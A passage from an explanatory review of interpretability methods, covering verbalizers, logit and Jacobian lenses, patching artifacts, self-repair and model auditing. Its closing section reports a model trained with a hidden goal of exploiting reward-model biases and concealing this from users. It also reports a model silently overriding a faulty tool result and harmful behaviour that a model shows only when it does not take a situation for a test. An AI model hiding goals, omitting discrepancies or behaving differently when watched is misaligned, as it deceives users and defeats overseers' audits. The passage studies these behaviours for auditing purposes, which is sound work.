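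But descriptions did not always become more useful as reconstruction improved. Scores on all of their tests rose during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions became worse at mentioning plausible methods for mathematics problems and at revealing when a book was written. Scores on their test of whether a hint had influenced an answer hardly changed with longer training or with the changes in design. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probes found some such information, but in different models and with a different type of hint.

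Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. Researchers choose some facts in advance, and small linear predictors learn to read them from the model's activations while the model is training. The objective is

L = L_LM + wL_P

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting text, L_P is the error of the small predictors, and w sets how much they count. This encourages the model to keep the chosen facts in a form that a probe can read. In the artificial stories, new NLAs then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The cost was an increase of only 0.001 in the model's prediction error, measured in nats.

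The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. New verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time with RECAP, and almost never without it. More usefully, a separate probe could check the descriptions, ranking true claims above false ones with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for a model without RECAP. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The probe still detected the lies with a score of 0.95, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. This protection covers only facts that researchers thought to include during training, so it wouldn't help verify a description of a plan that no one had anticipated.

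## What else is needed before a projection supports a claim about mechanism?

Even a true description of an activation leaves out part of the mechanism, because it doesn't cover what later layers do with the activation. The two dog classifiers with different outgoing connections showed this. To find out what later layers do, researchers have to read the weights that lead out of the feature, or change the feature and measure what happens.

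### Describing a feature by its outputs

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token by multiplying its last activation by an unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens, introduced in 2020 by the blogger nostalgebraist, applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer. The scores are then W_U norm(h), where norm rescales the activation as the model would. Researchers can also replace h with a feature's direction to list the tokens the feature would promote if it fed straight into the output.

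A feature's inputs and outputs can be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition but promotes the idea of war. Someone who sees both can work out that the feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

One study compared labels based on top-activating examples with labels from two output-based methods. One method uses the logit lens, and the other amplifies the feature on random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. To test a label, the researchers generated texts while amplifying its feature, did the same for two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the label. For one group of features in Gemma-2 2B, labels from top examples passed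 this test 49% of the time and output-based labels 55% to 57%, where chance is 33%. But labels from top examples better predicted which inputs activate the feature. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often a feature detects and promotes the same words. They sampled 100 sparse autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and used the logit lens to list 20 tokens for each feature. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on its list. Its output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the researchers amplify the feature after a neutral prompt.

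Features rarely scored high on both measures. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores in the last third. For example, a feature in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

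A feature can have recognisable inputs and still get a low input score. People can easily describe what activates the feature for business competition, but it would score about zero because "war" is not among the words that activate it. The result therefore shows only that features seldom detect and promote the same words, not that features with clear inputs have weak effects. It is still a good reason not to predict a feature's effect from its input label.

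Discarding features with low output scores made steering more effective, raising the score on a standard benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the lower scores that the benchmark's creators obtained without filtering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it.

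The logit lens assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same directions as the last layer, so its results are often unreadable in early layers. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for changes between layers. It measures how a small change to an activation at position t affects the final activation at that position and every later one, then averages these derivatives over positions and 1,000 prompts:

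J = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)], with t′ ≥ t

The scores for an activation h are softmax(W_U norm(Jh)). The highest-scoring tokens are those that h makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to produce now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the response.

The basic version of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. It can also hide effects because it averages over contexts. If a feature raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the lens will show no effect. To find out what a feature does in a particular case, researchers have to intervene on it.

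### Patching along a direction

Three interventions are common. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or replacing it with an average or with its value on unrelated text. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to an activation. Patching copies an activation from one input to another. For example, a researcher might store a component's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for retrieving a landmark's location.

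To test a feature that is a direction v of length 1, researchers patch only the part of the activation that lies along v. If h_A and h_B are the activations on the two inputs, the patched activation is

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the output in exactly the expected way through a route the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and combines them with the weights (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value has no effect on the output because its weight is zero. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

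Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching only the first hidden value gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Patching only the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because patching along this direction uses the difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to make the second value nonzero. Seen alone, this result would wrongly suggest that the direction carries x to the output.

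The same thing can happen in a language model. GPT-2 Small can do indirect object identification. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's outgoing weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave a much more convincing result. Patching along it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the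 corresponding part.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and regards these effects as facts about how networks store information across many units. It points out that a direction can fail the test even when everyone accepts it. In the small network, the third hidden value carries x, but if we remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore and patch with what is left, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

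Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the accepted direction and the misleading one, because the remaining part points the same way for both. So the test can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can make the two directions swap roles.

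The evidence from GPT-2 has less of this problem because it also includes the comparison with the whole layer. But Wu and colleagues note that patching the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so a component that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Both sides would trust the residual stream direction more, which changed the answer in 75% of cases.

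Patching can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough patching of this kind will produce activations outside the natural range if that range has almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes. They also found such activations with three common methods, including sparse autoencoders.

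An activation outside the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues stress that whether such an activation is acceptable depends on the claim. It may be acceptable evidence that a direction can steer the model but poor evidence of how the model normally works. They cite experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, where claims about how the model normally works would need particular care.

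### Backups and redundant pathways

A small drop in performance after removing a component also doesn't show that the component was unimportant, because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one layer of attention heads (components that move information between tokens), a later layer appears to take over its function.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect on the correct token's score with how much the score drops when the head is removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcorrected, so the model did better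 without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from rescaling. A model divides the activation by a measure of the activation's size before computing the output. If two components contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), the total has length 5, and the first component's contribution after rescaling is 3/5, or 0.6. Removing the second component reduces the length to 3, so the first component's rescaled contribution rises to 1, even though its original contribution is unchanged.

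Other repairs involve components that had been nearly inactive. Three attention heads contribute heavily to GPT-2's performance on the task with Mary and John. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

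A backup component can look exactly like an irrelevant one while the main component is working. Suppose the output is the larger of a and b, a is normally 1, and b becomes 1 only when a is missing. Removing b has no effect while a is present, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once a is gone. Removing an irrelevant component has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues therefore score each component by how much its effect grows after they remove a chosen set of others. When they ranked GPT-2's heads this way, the known backups ranked above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The ranking was no longer useful when they instead removed other groups of heads whose removal did similar damage. The method requires a researcher to know the main components already.

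Overdetermination is a related problem in which several pathways are active together and each is enough to produce the behaviour. If a and b are both 1, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1. This wrongly suggests that neither matters, or that whichever one remains is the whole mechanism. Only removing both reveals the redundancy. With 20 components, there are more than a million combinations to remove.

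Méloux and colleagues point out that overdetermination, where several pathways exist at once, needs a different remedy from underspecification, where the evidence fits too many explanations. Restricting the explanations researchers accept, for example by preferring simpler ones, can help with underspecification. Overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions, because the other pathways remain even if researchers choose the simplest one.

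### Three projections that researchers followed up

The study of curve detectors is one of the most thorough attempts to move from a projection to a mechanism. In 2020 and 2021, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues examined a group of units in the image network InceptionV1. Optimised images and the photographs that activated each unit most suggested that each unit detected curves with a particular orientation. To test this, the researchers drew artificial curves of varying orientation and curvature. As a curve rotated, one unit's response faded and another's grew, as expected if the units detected different orientations.

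The researchers then read the weights leading into the units. Earlier units that detected lines along the preferred curve tended to have positive connections to them, and those that detected conflicting lines tended to have negative ones. Using this account, the researchers set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, without training. The new units responded to curves in much the same way as the originals. Putting them into the network restored part of the accuracy it had lost without the originals. It's much harder to build a working replacement by luck than to think of a plausible label, but because the recovery was partial, the account probably left something out.

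The couplet about the carrot and the rabbit received a more limited test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line and changed every element of the rabbit rhyme, so "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction Δ. They then steered the model at that one token:

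h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was large enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

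This is evidence that the description captures something that can influence the rhyme, but the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely. The researchers tried to rule this out with a different experiment. A system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number when asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so this result is harder to explain by saying that steering made a word in the edit more likely. However, the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

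Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In one conversation, descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the most obvious clue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The independent evidence in this case came from training data.

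This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with responses that had been left untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples. The discovery is impressive because the description led to a specific prediction that researchers could check without trusting the verbalizer. It supports a claim about where the behaviour came from more than a claim about how the network produces it. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the behaviour, and locating the components that choose the language would help show how the network produces it.

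### When the same units help one output and oppose another

Even after a careful intervention, a label such as "promotes dog" may be true of only one output. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, studies this by editing the background texture of photographs and measuring how the edit changes a margin, the difference between two class scores. For a small edit, the change in the margin is approximately

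τ = Σ ℓₖδhₖ

where δhₖ is the change in unit k and ℓₖ is how quickly the margin rises with that unit. For example, suppose an edit raises each of two units by 1. If margin A has sensitivities 3 and −1, the total effect is 2. Weakening the second unit's response makes the effect larger, so the unit opposes it. If margin B has sensitivities −1 and 3, the total is again 2, but weakening the second unit now makes the effect smaller. The unit's response to the edit is the same in both cases, so a projection that described only its inputs could not reveal the difference.

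Shu found candidate groups of channels with inversion methods, including the source-grounded inversion described earlier, but used the pictures only to form hypotheses, because a reconstruction can contain information that the activations don't. Suppose a unit computes the length of its input, so (3, 4) gives 5. Every point on the circle of radius 5 around the origin also gives 5, so the output contains no information about the input's direction. But the derivatives at (3, 4) are (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying them by the activation gives (3, 4), the original input. The direction came from the derivatives, as the missing information probably did in many of the ResNet18 reconstructions.

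To test the hypothesis about outputs, Shu selected two groups of 384 units in the vision transformer ViT-B/16 using one set of images. On 264 new photographs of birds, the intervention weakened each group's response to the background edit by 10%. These are the average changes in the size of the edit's effect on two margins, measured in the same forward pass:

| Group weakened | Margin A | Margin B |
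|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +0.00019 | −0.00011 |
| Group 2 | −0.00008 | +0.00041 |

On average, group 1 opposed the edit's effect on margin A and promoted its effect on margin B, while group 2 did the reverse. The changes are very small, partly because the intervention was mild, so they are weak evidence of how much these groups matter to the network's decisions. But the reversal is more convincing than a pattern found afterwards, because the groups were chosen in advance and tested on new images. In the language model Qwen2.5, changing how the prompt presented a question also reversed the average effect of an edit, although the weights, the edit and the possible answers stayed the same.

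The way researchers group units can also change the conclusion. If ten channels each contribute 1 and five each contribute −1, the total is 5. Its square, 25, is more than the sum of the squared contributions, 15, so by Shu's measure the channels reinforce each other overall. If we first add up the positive and negative channels separately, the two groups contribute 10 and −5. The squared total is still 25, but the sum of squares is now 125, so the groups appear to cancel. Shu found reinforcement among channels together with cancellation between groups in 248 of 444 photographs of pets.

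### From measurements to mechanisms

Hu and colleagues propose principles for drawing conclusions from such evidence. They begin with the measurement, because changing the patching procedure or score can lead to different conclusions about the same network. Researchers should also treat the choice of what to explain as a hypothesis. A dog detector may be a single unit, a direction or a pattern across many units, and evidence at one level can challenge an explanation at another. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode task information after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for it.

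The next principles distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses, and causal relevance from a causal role. Zebra finches show why the second distinction matters. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts their singing, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. To establish a causal role, researchers should state which operation a component performs, then predict where and when an intervention will have an effect and which other quantities will stay the same.

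Knowing what each component does is not enough to know how the components work together. When a mouse prepares a movement, both halves of a motor region show activity that predicts it. Researchers briefly silenced one half, and its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern. That result alone might have suggested that the silenced half was dispensable. But when they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggested that each half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

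Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks or models, and reconsidering the original explanation in light of the results. For example, individual sparse autoencoder features can differ between training runs while the larger subspaces they occupy remain similar. In that case, an explanation based on the subspace may be more reliable than one based on a particular feature. These principles are a guide to designing studies, and no single study has to address all of them.

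Applied to projections, they imply that each claim needs its own evidence and has its own characteristic artifacts:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Artifact to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| These inputs drive the feature | The feature fires on new examples and stays low on near misses; controlled edits to the input have the predicted effect | Details from the prior or generator, and content that merely accompanies the real cause |
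| The activation carries this information | A stated decoder recovers it from the activation on new inputs and beats suitable controls, such as activations from other inputs | Knowledge supplied by the decoder, or information that enters by another route |
| The network uses the feature | Changing the feature within its natural range changes the output more than matched control changes do | A dormant pathway or general damage that creates an effect; backups that hide one |
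| The feature plays this role | Interventions on new inputs confirm predictions about what will change and what will not, and rule out rival roles | A role that holds for only one output or context; redundant pathways mistaken for a single mechanism |

A claim about a role generally needs evidence from the other rows as well. The research on curve detectors comes close to this standard, since the researchers tested the detectors' inputs, explained their weights and replaced the detectors. The edited couplet provides some evidence for the third row.

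### Auditing without a mechanism

Someone who wants to find problems in a model may not need to know its mechanism. Méloux and colleagues defend a pragmatic view in which explanations are models that help people predict and control a system. By this standard, a projection is worth using if audits with it find more problems than audits without it, even if many of its details are false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model exploited supposed biases in reward models, which score responses during training, and concealed this from users. An AI agent had to find the underlying cause of this behavior. Agents that could only talk to the model and read NLA descriptions, with no access to training data, sometimes found it, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

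Agents that could search the model's pretraining data often found the relevant documents almost immediately, and the descriptions did not help them further. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their connection to reward models, so an audit that finds nothing in one layer is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

Auditors can also use projections to decide where to apply slower methods. When a deliberately faulty tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the output and found that the model relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result.

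An auditor who intends to change the model needs stronger evidence. For example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the Jacobian lens during safety tests, and that removing these representations could bring out harmful behaviour that was otherwise concealed. If the removal only stops the model from treating the situation as a possible test, the model may also behave harmfully in ordinary use. If it also damages the model's ability to distinguish fiction from reality, the intervention itself could have caused the harmful behaviour. The auditor could distinguish these cases by removing the same representations in ordinary conversations and stories and checking whether anything else changes.
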